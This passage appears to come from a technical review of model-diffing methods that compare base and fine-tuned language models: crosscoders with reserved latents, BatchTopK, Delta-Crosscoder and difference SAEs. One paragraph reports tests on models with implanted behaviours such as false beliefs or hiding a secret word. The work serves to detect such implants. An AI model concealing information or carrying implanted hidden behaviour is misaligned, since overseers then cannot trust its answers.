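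Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had found the same competition in L1 crosscoders. Exclusive latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated things. In synthetic data, exclusive latents fired more often than shared ones when there were about as many latents as true features, or fewer, but not when there were many more. They suggest that when latents are scarce, an exclusive latent has to encode more information to be worth including. They therefore reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 latents for shared features, made each reserved latent use the same direction in both models, and reduced the penalty on these latents to between a tenth and a fifth of the usual level. Most exclusive latents then had a single clear meaning. The L1 penalty still applied in full to the other latents, so complete shrinkage was still possible.

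*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) instead reserves latents for each model and fixes their directions in the other model at zero. It uses BatchTopK to choose the active latents. In synthetic data with 2,048 concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model, this design recovered more exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder, but usually with more false positives. Because the zeros are set in advance, they are not evidence of how the models differ.

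They therefore tested exclusivity by training a separate linear map between Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They used it to carry each latent's direction into the other model and checked whether steering had the same effect there. Transfer failed more often for latents from the reserved groups than for the most extreme latents of a standard BatchTopK crosscoder. Even those extreme latents had directions of nonzero length in both models, which fits with the L1 penalty causing the exact zeros.

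Narrow fine-tuning is harder, as the reasoning and medical models showed. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, also use BatchTopK, citing shrinkage and decoupling as reasons to avoid L1. They add a term to the loss for the difference between the two models' activations:

$$\big\|(\mathbf{x}^{\text{ft}}-\mathbf{x}^{\text{base}}) - (W^{\text{ft}}-W^{\text{base}})\,\mathbf{f}_{\text{non-shared}}\big\|_2^2$$

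Here "ft" marks the fine-tuned model, $W$ is a decoder matrix, and $\mathbf{f}_{\text{non-shared}}$ contains the activations of the 80% of latents not reserved for shared features. A small change that barely affects either reconstruction can make up a large part of this difference. Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten models with implanted behaviours, such as false beliefs or hiding a secret word. In each model, it found latents that changed the behaviour when used for steering. It did better than other SAE-based methods and about as well as methods that use no autoencoder.

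A simpler alternative is to train an ordinary SAE on only the difference between the two models' activations. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, found that such an SAE closed 88% of the behavioural gap on Gemma 2 2B, compared with 60% for a crosscoder. A version with only 2,304 latents still closed 82%, so the advantage did not come from a larger dictionary. They concluded that crosscoders may not be the best default for comparing a model with its fine-tuned version. But subtracting activations requires two models whose coordinates correspond, so this method cannot directly compare models as different as Llama and Qwen.
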